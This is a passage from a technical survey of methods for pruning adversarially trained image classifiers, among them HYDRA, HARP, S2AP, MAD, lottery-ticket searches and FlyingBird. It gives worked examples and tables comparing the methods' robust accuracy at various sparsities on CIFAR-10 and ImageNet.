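ADMM still ranks weights by size. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the loss under attack to choose which weights to keep. During the pruning step, it leaves the trained weights unchanged and gives each one a score that gradient descent can adjust.

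In the forward pass, the network uses only the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. PGD attacks this pruned network, and the resulting loss updates the scores. Choosing the top k has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the straight-through estimator, which treats each mask entry as if it were the score. The gradient for a score is then the weight's value times the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight after masking. Pruned weights also receive this gradient, so they can return if restoring them would lower the loss.

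The scores start out proportional to the trained weights:

s = √(6 / fan-in) · θ / max|θ|

Here max|θ| is the largest absolute weight in the layer, and fan-in is the number of inputs to each of its units. So HYDRA starts with the same choice of weights to keep as magnitude pruning, then improves that choice.

A classifier with four weights shows how this can save a small weight. It multiplies each input by its weight and answers "+1" if the sum is positive. Only two weights may stay, and the attacker can change each input by 0.5. For an example whose correct class is +1, the inputs and weights are as follows (the scores omit the constant factor √(6/fan-in)):

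| Weight | Input | Starting score | Contribution to the sum during the attack | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.40 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, if switched on | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.90, if switched on | 0.75 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.8 and 0.6, and the sum under attack is 0.34. The attack changes only the first two inputs, because the others don't affect the pruned network. With the loss log(1 + exp(−sum)) and a learning rate of 1, each score rises by 0.416 times the contribution in the table. After one step, the 0.3 weight has a higher score than the 0.6 weight and replaces it. The attacker can now lower the fourth input, but the sum under attack rises to 0.40 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.15.

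The weight of 0.6 is large, but its input is smaller than the budget, so an attacker can turn its contribution against the correct answer. The weight of 0.3 has an input that the attacker can barely change. Sehwag and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where HYDRA removed most of the very small weights but kept some small ones and dropped some large ones.

The method was tested on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

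| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grows from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 points at 99%. Much of this lead comes from HYDRA's starting scores. With random starting scores, it reached only about 45% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, less than magnitude pruning. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 3.6 points for the dense network and 3.7 points for the 95% sparse one, so the PGD results were about as reliable for the pruned network as for the original.

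In a separate comparison at 99% sparsity, HYDRA gave VGG-16 a robust accuracy of 37.9%, compared with 34.1% for ADMM. The gap was widest on MobileNetV2, which is already a compact network. Its accuracy was 10% with ADMM, the level of random guessing, while HYDRA reached a clean accuracy of 39.7% and a robust accuracy of 26.4%. HYDRA also used less compute, since its search took 20 epochs and ADMM's took 100.

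Choosing which weights to prune can by itself make a network robust. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to remove half the weights of an ordinarily trained VGG-16 without changing the rest, and its robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.5%.

HYDRA works less well on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a dense ResNet-50 reached 32.0% robust accuracy. Pruning with HYDRA lowered this to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%.

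### HARP: how much to prune in each layer

HYDRA and the ADMM method remove the same share of weights from every layer, although layers differ greatly in size. The first layer of VGG-16 has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, while some later layers have more than two million. At 99.9% sparsity, the first layer keeps only two weights. The later layers then receive information about the image from at most two of the 64 filters, each of which uses a single colour value at each position.

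Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, developed HARP, which learns each layer's share along with the scores. It minimises

E [ max over δ of L( θ ⊙ M, x + δ, y ) ] + γ · max{ N / (a · p) − 1, 0 }

The scores S and the layer settings r together determine the mask M. N is the number of weights the mask keeps, p is the total number of weights, and a is the share that should remain. For a target of 1%, a mask that keeps 5% of the weights has a penalty of 4γ, and one that keeps 1% or less has none. The penalty depends only on the total, so the network can spend its allowance wherever it lowers the loss most. The share that layer l keeps is

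a_l = (1 − a_min) · sigmoid(r_l) + a_min

where a_min is a tenth of the target share. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust r_l freely. HARP starts with the same share in every layer and a small γ, then raises γ in steps until the network reaches its target size. In one run on VGG-16, this happened at γ = 0.11, after which γ stayed fixed and the remaining training lowered the loss under attack.

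HARP tends to prune the middle layers more heavily than the first and last. Keeping more of the outer layers adds few weights because those layers are small. At 99% sparsity, VGG-16 keeps about 147,000 weights, and the whole first layer would account for little more than 1% of them.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared the three methods on the same adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the dense network had 82.89% clean accuracy and 45.30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

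| Method | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 71.42% / 37.64% | 26.39% / 18.80% |
| HYDRA | 75.53% / 40.89% | 34.55% / 23.97% |
| HARP | 80.13% / 45.58% | 63.80% / 34.32% |

At 99.9% sparsity, HARP keeps a robust accuracy of about 34% with roughly 11,000 weights. At 99%, it appears to lose no robustness, but this depends on the starting network. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained the dense ResNet-18 with TRADES, pruning lowered its robust accuracy from 49.48% to 45.53%. This pruned network was about as robust as the one that appeared to lose nothing, so the difference in loss is mainly because the other dense network was less robust to begin with.

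They also tested each half of the method alone. On VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, learning only the layer shares gave 46.74% robust accuracy under PGD, and learning only the scores gave 39.80%. At 99.9% sparsity, learning only the scores was better, at 34.03% compared with 28.02% for the shares. Learning both gave the highest robust accuracy at each sparsity, with 48.71% at 99% and 37.36% at 99.9%.

A fixed formula can sometimes replace the learned shares. LAMP, a method from ordinary pruning, sets them according to the magnitudes of the weights. With LAMP's shares, HYDRA's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 under PGD rose from 45.84% to 50.07% at 99% sparsity, almost as high as HARP's 50.36%. But on ImageNet, LAMP's shares made HYDRA worse. HARP did better there than HYDRA with or without them, but at 99% sparsity its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.24%, compared with 28.79% for the dense network.

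### S2AP: making the choice of weights more stable

A small change in the scores can alter which weights a method keeps. In the four-weight example, the scores of the second and fourth weights after one step are 0.725 and 0.749. Moving each score slightly more than 0.012 toward the other would reverse their order and nearly double the loss, from 0.28 to 0.54. When a small change in the scores can raise the loss this much, the loss is called sharp in the space of scores.

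Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, proposed an addition to HYDRA and HARP that looks for scores where this does not happen. With R for the average loss under attack, it solves

min over s of max over z of R( θ ⊙ M(s + z) ), with ‖z‖ ≤ κ · ‖s‖ in every layer

This resembles adversarial training, with the scores in place of the image. For each batch, the method first attacks the images as usual. It then takes one gradient step on the scores to raise the loss, and shrinks the resulting change z in any layer where it exceeds a limit κ. Next, it computes the gradient at the altered scores, uses it to update them, and subtracts z. The limit is small, between 0.001 and 0.0075 for convolutional networks. The first five of the 20 pruning epochs run without z.

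Piras and colleagues found that S2AP reduced sharpness, which they measured as the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. The mask also changed less during the search. However, the measured curvature is that of the smooth approximation provided by the straight-through estimator. The true loss stays flat as the scores change until one weight replaces another in the mask, and then it jumps.

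The gains in robustness are small but fairly consistent. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of 24 combinations of network, sparsity and pruning method. The average gain over all 24 was 0.7 points, and the largest was 1.3. With HARP on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, for example, robust accuracy rose from 49.47% to 50.34%. On ImageNet, the gains were 1.0 to 4.1 points. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were erratic. With HYDRA on a WideResNet, S2AP lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11.2 at 99%.

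Better masks may not explain all of the improvement, because S2AP also changes the fine-tuning. It applies the same idea to the weights, while the original methods use plain adversarial fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the S2AP masks for HARP on ResNet-18 were better by 0.2 to 0.9 points at three of four sparsities. The largest difference was on VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy before fine-tuning was 36.41% with S2AP and 24.22% without it. After fine-tuning, most of this advantage had disappeared, and the figures were 42.04% and 41.38%.

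The extra computation is modest because the attack on the images already takes ten gradient computations per batch. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27.

### Adversarial saliency

Another approach is to estimate how much the loss would rise without a given weight. In ordinary pruning, this idea dates from 1989. At the end of successful training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of removing a weight w depends on the curvature H of the loss in its direction:

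increase in loss ≈ ½ · H · w²

Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 would raise the loss by an estimated 0.5, while removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 2 would raise it by only 0.25. Magnitude pruning would wrongly remove the first weight because it is smaller.

Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, adapted this to robust networks with a method called MAD. They point out that an adversarially trained network still misclassifies many attacked images, so the slope of its loss under attack is not close to zero. For each attacked image, MAD therefore first searches for a soft mask, with entries between 0 and 1, that minimizes the loss. It then uses the curvature to estimate each weight's "adversarial saliency", which is how much the weight contributes to the difference in loss between the masked and unmasked networks. MAD averages this saliency over the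 training images and removes the weights with the lowest values.

The full table of curvatures for ResNet-18 would have more than 10¹⁴ entries, one for every pair of weights. MAD approximates it and considers only pairs within the same filter. Saliency was highest in the first layers, which fits HARP's tendency to prune them less.

At 90% sparsity, MAD pruning reduced the robust accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 only from 45.9% to 45.1% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy did not fall. Removing the weights with the highest saliency instead gave 38.7% robust accuracy, slightly worse than removing weights at random, so the saliency estimate carries information about robustness.

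At 99% sparsity, MAD's robust accuracy fell to 35.0% and its clean accuracy to 61.5%. The drop may have happened because the curvature formula is accurate only for small changes to a network, and removing 99% of the weights is a large one. Zhao and Wressnegger found that HARP matched MAD's robustness at this sparsity with only a tenth as many weights, although they used MAD's published figures because they could not fully reproduce its results.

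### Removing whole filters

Most of the figures above come from removing single weights, which saves little time on ordinary processors. Ye and colleagues also compared kinds of pruning on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Removing single weights preserved accuracy and robustness best, followed by column pruning and then by removing whole filters. Column pruning removes the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer.

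Scores can rank filters or channels as well as weights. HARP's version for channels gives each input channel one score, and its penalty counts operations instead of weights. In networks with shortcuts, a block's output must have as many channels as the input that the shortcut adds to it, so HARP keeps the same share of channels in each shortcut layer as in the layer it connects to.

Published results differ on how much this reduces robustness. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of a VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning. Zhao and Wressnegger also found that HYDRA did serious damage when it only halved the number of operations. But in the S2AP experiments, Piras and colleagues report almost no loss for HYDRA on a ResNet-18 cut to a quarter of its operations, with robust accuracy of 49.32% compared with 49.36% for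 the dense network.

When ResNet-18 was pruned to a fifteenth of its operations, its robust accuracy dropped to 38.69% with HYDRA but was still 48.28% with HARP. On VGG-16, the same reduction lowered robust accuracy from 45.09% for the dense network to 37.38% with HARP and 33.15% with HYDRA.

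## Pruning before or during robust training

HYDRA, HARP and similar methods prune a dense network that has already been adversarially trained. That training takes a lot of compute, and pruning then discards most of the resulting weights. Other methods avoid training the dense network in full by choosing the pruning mask before the main training run, or by continuing to change it during the run.

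### Lottery tickets

Pruning before training rests on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. The hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can learn as well on its own as the full network does, provided it keeps its starting weights. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they saved the starting weights, trained the network, removed the smallest weights and reset the others to their saved values. They repeated this until few enough weights were left.

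Only the pruning mask carries over from one round to the next. For example, a weight that starts at 0.3 and grows to 0.8 survives the pruning but goes back to 0.3 for the next round, while a weight that shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02 is permanently removed.

In *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues combined adversarial training with repeated pruning. They used a fully connected network with 266,200 weights, two MNIST-style data sets and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights in the first two layers and 10% in the last. After all 20 rounds, about 3,200 weights, or 1.2%, were left. They concluded that the procedure finds networks both sparse and robust. But each round was a full training run of 50,000 steps, so the search took 20 times as much training as a single network.

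Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, did the search with much less computation. They pruned only once, removing 80% of the weights, and found the mask by training against the one-step gradient-sign attack instead of PGD. The network that produced the mask had almost no robustness to PGD: it classified 89% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 0.4% under 20-step PGD. Yet after they reset the weights and trained the subnetwork with PGD, it was about as robust as one whose mask came from PGD training. The mask therefore can't have worked by passing on robustness from the first network.

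On VGG-16, the subnetwork reached 45.73% robust accuracy after 60 epochs, compared with 44.78% for the dense network after 100. On WideResNet-34-10, the subnetwork reached 50.37% under 20-step PGD after 40 epochs, compared with 50.07% for the dense network after 100. Finding the mask and training the subnetwork took 69,552 seconds, compared with 134,764 for training the dense network. When the subnetwork also trained for 100 epochs, the search and training together took 13% longer than ordinary adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues did not train the dense network on the 40-epoch schedule, so it is unclear how much of the time saved depends on the mask.

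Ye and colleagues concluded from MNIST experiments that winning tickets do not exist under adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the small network ended up giving the same answer for every image, while VGG-16 yielded winning tickets on the same data. Another possible explanation, from *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020), is that pruning layer by layer turns the smallest layers into bottlenecks. That paper's search ranked the weights of all layers together and found winning tickets.

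Although robust tickets exist, resetting the weights is not necessarily a good idea. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites experiments by Jordao and colleagues in which fine-tuning the trained weights gave better robustness than resetting them.

### RobustBird: a mask from a few epochs of ordinary training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shortened the search further in *Sparsity Winning Twice*. Their method, RobustBird, trains the dense network on clean images and, after every epoch, makes a mask of the weights that magnitude pruning would remove. It compares each mask with the previous one. Once the last few masks barely differ, it stops this training, resets the weights and starts adversarial training on the subnetwork.

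Masks from ordinary training worked slightly better than masks from adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, they gave 25.83% robust accuracy, compared with 25.34% for masks found with PGD. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) reports that robust tickets made of whole structures also emerge early in training.

Which weights the mask keeps may matter less than how many it keeps in each layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, RobustBird reached 49.09% accuracy under PGD. Removing weights at random reached 49.74% when a formula set each layer's share, and 47.09% without the formula. This agrees with the experiments on HARP, where learning the layer shares alone recovered much of the robustness.

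### Scratch tickets: robust networks with random weights

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) used trainable scores, as HYDRA does, to search for a mask in a network whose weights stayed at their random starting values.

Choosing which random weights to keep can replace training because the weights' effects add up. Suppose a classifier needs a connection of strength 0.7 between an input and an output, and the random network has four parallel paths with strengths 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.1. Removing the last path leaves 0.7. A larger network has more paths to choose from, so it can come closer to the needed strength.

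On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that kept 20% of its random weights was only 2.08 points less robust than the adversarially trained dense network. Fu and colleagues found comparable accuracy when 5% to 40% of the weights remained. With more than 60%, the subnetwork was so similar to the original random network that its predictions were mostly guesses. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-101 that kept a quarter of its random weights reached 26.68% robust accuracy, compared with 25.46% for a trained dense ResNet-18 of about the same size.

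Searching for a robust subnetwork in an untrained network takes about as much computation as adversarial training, since it needs the same attacks and gradients. The search also failed when Fu and colleagues removed whole channels, the kind of pruning that helps most on small devices. Subnetworks found in an adversarially trained network were always more robust than those of the same size found in an untrained one.

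In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got much weaker results from the published scratch-ticket code. A ResNet-34 at 99% sparsity reached 34.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.26% for the dense network. The original claim was about networks that keep at least 5% of their weights, so this result does not refute it. Their own search is similar but sets every weight to +1 or −1, and it reached 43.23% at 80% sparsity.

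The share of weights kept in each layer again explains most of the difference. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues kept the same share of every layer, as the scratch-ticket code does, the robust accuracy from their own search also fell to 34.57% at 99% sparsity. They then made the number of weights kept in each layer proportional to n^p, where n is the layer's size and p is between 0 and 1. For example, if one layer has 1,000 weights, another has a million, and 10,010 are kept in total, the small layer keeps 10 weights with p = 1 and about 307 with p = 0.5. On ResNet-34, p = 0.1 raised robust accuracy at 99% sparsity to 44.88%.

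Such a network takes up very little storage. A ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 has about 21.3 million weights, so keeping 1% of them at one bit each takes 27 KB. Storing the mask adds about 215 KB with the best possible code. The total would easily fit in a microcontroller's flash, although the activations would need as much RAM as before.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also ran several other methods at 99% sparsity. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and its results use ResNet-34 and a perturbation budget of 2/255.

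| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 41.50% | 43.26% | 43.24% | 53.92% |
| Small dense network of equal size | 28.13% | 38.81% | 26.03% | 25.40% |
| Scratch tickets | 31.98% | 34.95% | 35.40% | 17.54% |
| Random weights of +1 or −1 | 39.65% | 45.06% | 42.72% | 33.04% |
| HYDRA | 40.20% | 42.73% | 44.14% | 43.18% |
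| FlyingBird | 42.15% | 45.86% | 35.91% | 37.70% |
| Bayesian connectivity sampling | 39.60% | 43.51% | 41.85% | Below 3% |

Several sparse networks match the dense one on CIFAR-10, but the dense networks here are weak. Chen and colleagues report 47.41% accuracy for a dense ResNet-18 under the same attack and budget, almost six points higher than the dense result here. On the harder ImageNet100, every sparse network is at least ten points behind the dense one.

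### FlyingBird: pruning and regrowing

FlyingBird, also from Chen and colleagues, starts with a random mask and revises it throughout adversarial training, so it can correct early mistakes that a fixed mask would keep. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest of the remaining weights and restores an equal number of missing ones. If the network has a million weights and the current exchange rate is 20%, it removes 200,000 weights and restores 200,000 others. The rate starts at 50% and falls gradually, so the mask changes less towards the end of training.

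FlyingBird restores the pruned weights with the largest gradients and starts them at zero, so the network's output does not change at first. The gradient g measures how quickly the loss would fall if the weight moved away from zero. One step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η·g², so restoring a weight with a gradient of 0.3 lowers the loss about nine times as much as restoring one with a gradient of 0.1.

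FlyingBird+ also adjusts the sparsity. It tracks the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on a validation set. If the gap has widened in most of the last five epochs, which suggests overfitting, it removes slightly more weights than it restores. If the validation loss has stopped improving, it restores more. In one experiment that began at 80% sparsity, the final network needed half as many operations per image as FlyingBird's.

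### TwinRep and Bayesian connectivity sampling

*Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes TwinRep, a method that replaces each weight θ with a product of two numbers, w₁·w₂, and trains both. After some epochs, TwinRep removes the weights with the smallest products and continues training the rest. At the end, it multiplies each pair of factors together, so the finished network is no larger than usual.

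The product pushes unneeded weights towards zero because of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every trained number slightly at each step. If the two factors are equally large, one step changes the weight by about

−2·η·|θ|·( g + λ·sign(θ) )

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight can grow only if the loss pulls it away from zero with a gradient larger than λ. Otherwise it keeps shrinking. In ordinary training, the change is −η·(g + λ·θ), so the decay on a weight of 0.01 is only 0.01·λ, and a gradient a hundred times weaker is enough to preserve it. TwinRep therefore produces many weights so close to zero that removing them does little harm.

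Bayesian connectivity sampling, which Özdenizci and Legenstein introduced in 2021, keeps the number of weights fixed throughout training but chooses the connections partly at random. As Piras and colleagues describe it, the method combines the loss under attack with a prior, a probability distribution that favours sparse networks. Together these define how probable each set of weights is given the data, and the method samples the network's connections from this distribution. It is more likely to choose connections that lower the loss under attack, but it can also choose others.

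Li, Qiu and colleagues compared both methods with HYDRA on CIFAR-10, using TRADES and 500,000 extra images. The figures are for AutoAttack.

| Method | VGG-16, 90% sparsity | VGG-16, 99% sparsity | WideResNet-28-4, 90% sparsity | WideResNet-28-4, 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 45.5% | 37.2% | 51.7% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian connectivity sampling | 45.0% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 40.2% |
| TwinRep | 47.1% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 42.9% |

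TwinRep leads by almost five points on VGG-16 but has no lead on the WideResNet. The VGG-16 lead may come partly from the share of weights kept in each layer, since TwinRep, unlike HYDRA, compares weights across the whole network.

*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) examines a brain-inspired method of regrowing connections that had outperformed fully connected networks with only 1% of their connections. In this study, robustness means withstanding the removal of further connections, which is closer to a hardware fault than to an adversarial example.

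### Sparsity as a brake on robust overfitting

Sparse training can also reduce robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best checkpoint, chosen on validation images, and at the end of training. The sparse networks in the table come from FlyingBird.

| Network | Sparsity | Weights kept | Best | End of training | Drop |
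|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 11.2 million | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 4.5 million | 51.20% | 43.58% | 7.62 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 2.2 million | 51.62% | 46.37% | 5.25 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 1.1 million | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.6 million | 49.62% | 48.46% | 1.16 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0% | 46.2 million | 54.73% | 46.83% | 7.90 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80% | 9.2 million | 55.34% | 46.79% | 8.55 |
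| WideResNet-34-10 | 90% | 4.6 million | 54.27% | 46.16% | 8.11 |

A network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise the attacked training images. By the end of training, the dense ResNet-18 classified about 82% of these images correctly, while the 90% sparse version classified only about 68%. The sparse network did better on test images, however. Chen and colleagues also found that the sparse networks ended training in flatter regions of the loss, which are often associated with better results on new data.

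The number of weights left seems to affect overfitting more than the share removed. Both networks with about 4.5 million weights overfitted as badly as their dense versions, although one was 60% sparse and the other 90%. Removing 90% of a very large network's weights may therefore not reduce overfitting.

Early stopping gives a dense network most of the benefit of sparse training. The dense ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.41% at its best point and 41.59% at the end of training. FlyingBird at 80% sparsity reached 47.55% and ended at 43.57%. Sparsity barely raised the best robust accuracy, but FlyingBird matched the dense network with a fifth of the weights.

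Low capacity alone doesn't give a good result. A small dense ResNet with as many weights as the 90% sparse one dropped by only 1.33 points, but its best robust accuracy was 46.81%, over four points below FlyingBird's. The comparison doesn't control for computation, since the small network needed about a sixth as many operations per image.

### What sparse training saves

Chen and colleagues counted the operations needed to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including the mask search. The table compares these counts with those for ordinary adversarial training of the dense network.

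| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Train the dense network fully, prune, reset and retrain | 125% | 114% |
| RobustBird | 27% | 17% |
| FlyingBird | 31% | 18% |
| FlyingBird+ | 16% | 9% |

At 80% sparsity, FlyingBird needs 31% of the operations rather than 20% because it keeps more weights in layers that apply each weight at many positions in the image.

These savings depend on a processor that skips every zero, which ordinary processors can't do. In the WideResNet experiment of Li, Wang and colleagues, one epoch took 1,352 seconds with 80% of the weights removed and 1,348 seconds with none. Their method saved time only because it needed fewer epochs. On an ordinary processor, FlyingBird would take about as long as training the dense network once, which is still less than HYDRA's three steps take.

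## How much robustness survives pruning

The results for HYDRA, HARP, FlyingBird and competing methods come from papers that used different dense networks, training recipes and attacks. Piras and colleagues therefore added a benchmark to their survey of 26 methods. They re-ran 11 implementations in 168 model settings and measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

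The table gives robust accuracy for four of the methods on CIFAR-10, with single weights removed from a ResNet-18.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |

At 90% sparsity, all four methods are within 3.2 points of each other. FlyingBird leads up to 95%, and HARP leads at 99%, where only about 112,000 weights remain. PwoA, which fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation, matches HARP at 90% but loses 16.4 points by 99%.

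Some of the differences come from the dense networks. HARP started from one with 49.48% robust accuracy and HYDRA from one with 46.92%. At 90% sparsity, HARP had lost 4.1 points and HYDRA 3.6, so HARP's better score there is due to its better starting network. At 99%, HYDRA had lost 8.1 points and HARP still only 4.0. Since HARP's loss is almost the same at all three sparsities, most of it probably has another cause than the number of missing weights, perhaps the fine-tuning. (FlyingBird trains a sparse network from the start, so it has no dense starting point.)

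### Layer shares matter more than elaborate scores

The choice of how much to prune in each layer made the most difference in the benchmark. HARP and FlyingBird let the pruned share vary between layers, while HYDRA and PwoA remove the same share from every layer. At 99% sparsity, FlyingBird, the weaker of the two flexible methods, is still 3.2 points ahead of HYDRA.

LAMP, the formula whose layer shares improved HYDRA on CIFAR-10, costs very little to compute. It gives each weight w the score

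w² / (sum of the squares of all weights in the same layer that are at least as large as w, including w itself)

and removes the weights with the lowest scores in the whole network. Suppose one layer has the weights 3, 2 and 1, the next has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and only three of the six can stay. Ranking all six by size would keep 3, 2 and 1 and delete the second layer completely, so that nothing about the image could get through. LAMP's scores are 1, 0.31 and 0.07 in the first layer and 1, 0.36 and 0.14 in the second, so it keeps 3, 0.4 and 0.3.

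LAMP scores rank the weights within a layer by size, so LAMP is plain magnitude pruning with a rule for how many weights each layer keeps. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, which keeps small layers from disappearing. LAMP needs only a sort, with no attacks on the training images, yet Piras and colleagues found that it beat some more complex methods. A new method that needs many epochs of attacks to find its mask should at least do better than LAMP.

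Removing individual weights usually preserved more robustness than removing filters, as Ye and colleagues had also found. TwinRep on CIFAR-10 was the exception. This single result is weak evidence, but it would be worth following up because filter pruning saves far more time on ordinary processors.

### Overstated robustness and crossing curves

The papers that introduced these methods had overstated robust accuracy by up to 6.4 points. That is twice the gap between the best and worst of the four methods in the table at 90% sparsity, so a ranking based on the published figures could easily be wrong. But Zhao and Wressnegger had already used AutoAttack to evaluate HARP, and their 45.53% at 99% sparsity is almost identical to the benchmark's 45.50%.

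The ranking of pruning methods also depends on the perturbation budget. To compare methods at many budgets, Piras and colleagues used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Robust accuracy at a given budget is then the share of images that need a larger perturbation than the budget allows. One run of HO-FMN gives robust accuracy at every budget, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each.

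The benchmark's curves of accuracy against attack budget cross, so the best method at 8/255 may not be the best one for an application in which attackers can change images by more or less. For example, suppose that five test images need changes of at least 3, 9, 10, 11 and 12 (in units of 1/255) to fool network A, and 5, 6, 7, 13 and 15 to fool network B. With a budget of 4, B is more robust, with 100% accuracy under attack against A's 80%. A leads by 80% to 40% with a budget of 8, and B leads by 40% to 0% with a budget of 12.

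### Later results

When they developed S2AP, Piras and colleagues reran HARP and HYDRA, this time with the TRADES loss in every step and 100 epochs each for initial training and fine-tuning. The table compares these runs with the benchmark, again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Version | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, benchmark | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
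| HARP, new run | 49.47% | 48.29% | 42.24% |
| HARP with S2AP | 50.34% | 49.50% | 42.98% |
| HYDRA, benchmark | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HYDRA, new run | 46.76% | 42.95% | 36.10% |
| HYDRA with S2AP | 47.27% | 44.21% | 37.24% |

HARP's robust accuracy in the new runs is 4.1 points higher than in the benchmark at 90% sparsity and 3.3 points lower at 99%. Chance can't explain these gaps, because repeated runs of HARP differed by less than half a point. HARP's nearly constant robust accuracy in the benchmark therefore depends on the recipe. With the recipe used in the new runs, it drops by 7.2 points between 90% and 99% sparsity. Changing the recipe also made a larger difference to HARP than S2AP did.

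*Two is Better than One* (2025) introduces a defence that combines several compact networks. The paper states that all earlier pruning methods failed to maintain robustness at high sparsity. That holds for PwoA and, to a lesser degree, for HYDRA. It is hard to reconcile with HARP's benchmark results, though the new runs give it some support.

Another recent method, TSCNC, favours small weights that matter for robustness. According to *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), it outperformed HYDRA by an average of 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.06% on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to HYDRA often leaving a layer with a rank-deficient weight matrix, which ignores some directions of its input. The layer could then fail to distinguish images of different classes, as in Kim and colleagues' proof. But changing the input in an ignored direction also has no effect on the layer's output, so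 ignoring a direction isn't necessarily a weakness.

Pruning reduces robustness much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the S2AP experiments, a ResNet-50 pruned with HARP had a robust accuracy of 33.01% at 80% sparsity, 24.05% at 90%, 21.12% at 95% and 12.92% at 99%. With HYDRA, robust accuracy fell from 29.71% to 11.40% over the same range. Clean accuracy with HARP fell from 61.48% to 28.65%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it barely changed.

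ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, about two million of them in the last layer. At 99% sparsity, only about 256,000 weights remain in the whole network to distinguish 1,000 classes. A sparsity that is tolerable on a ten-class task can therefore be far too high on a larger one.

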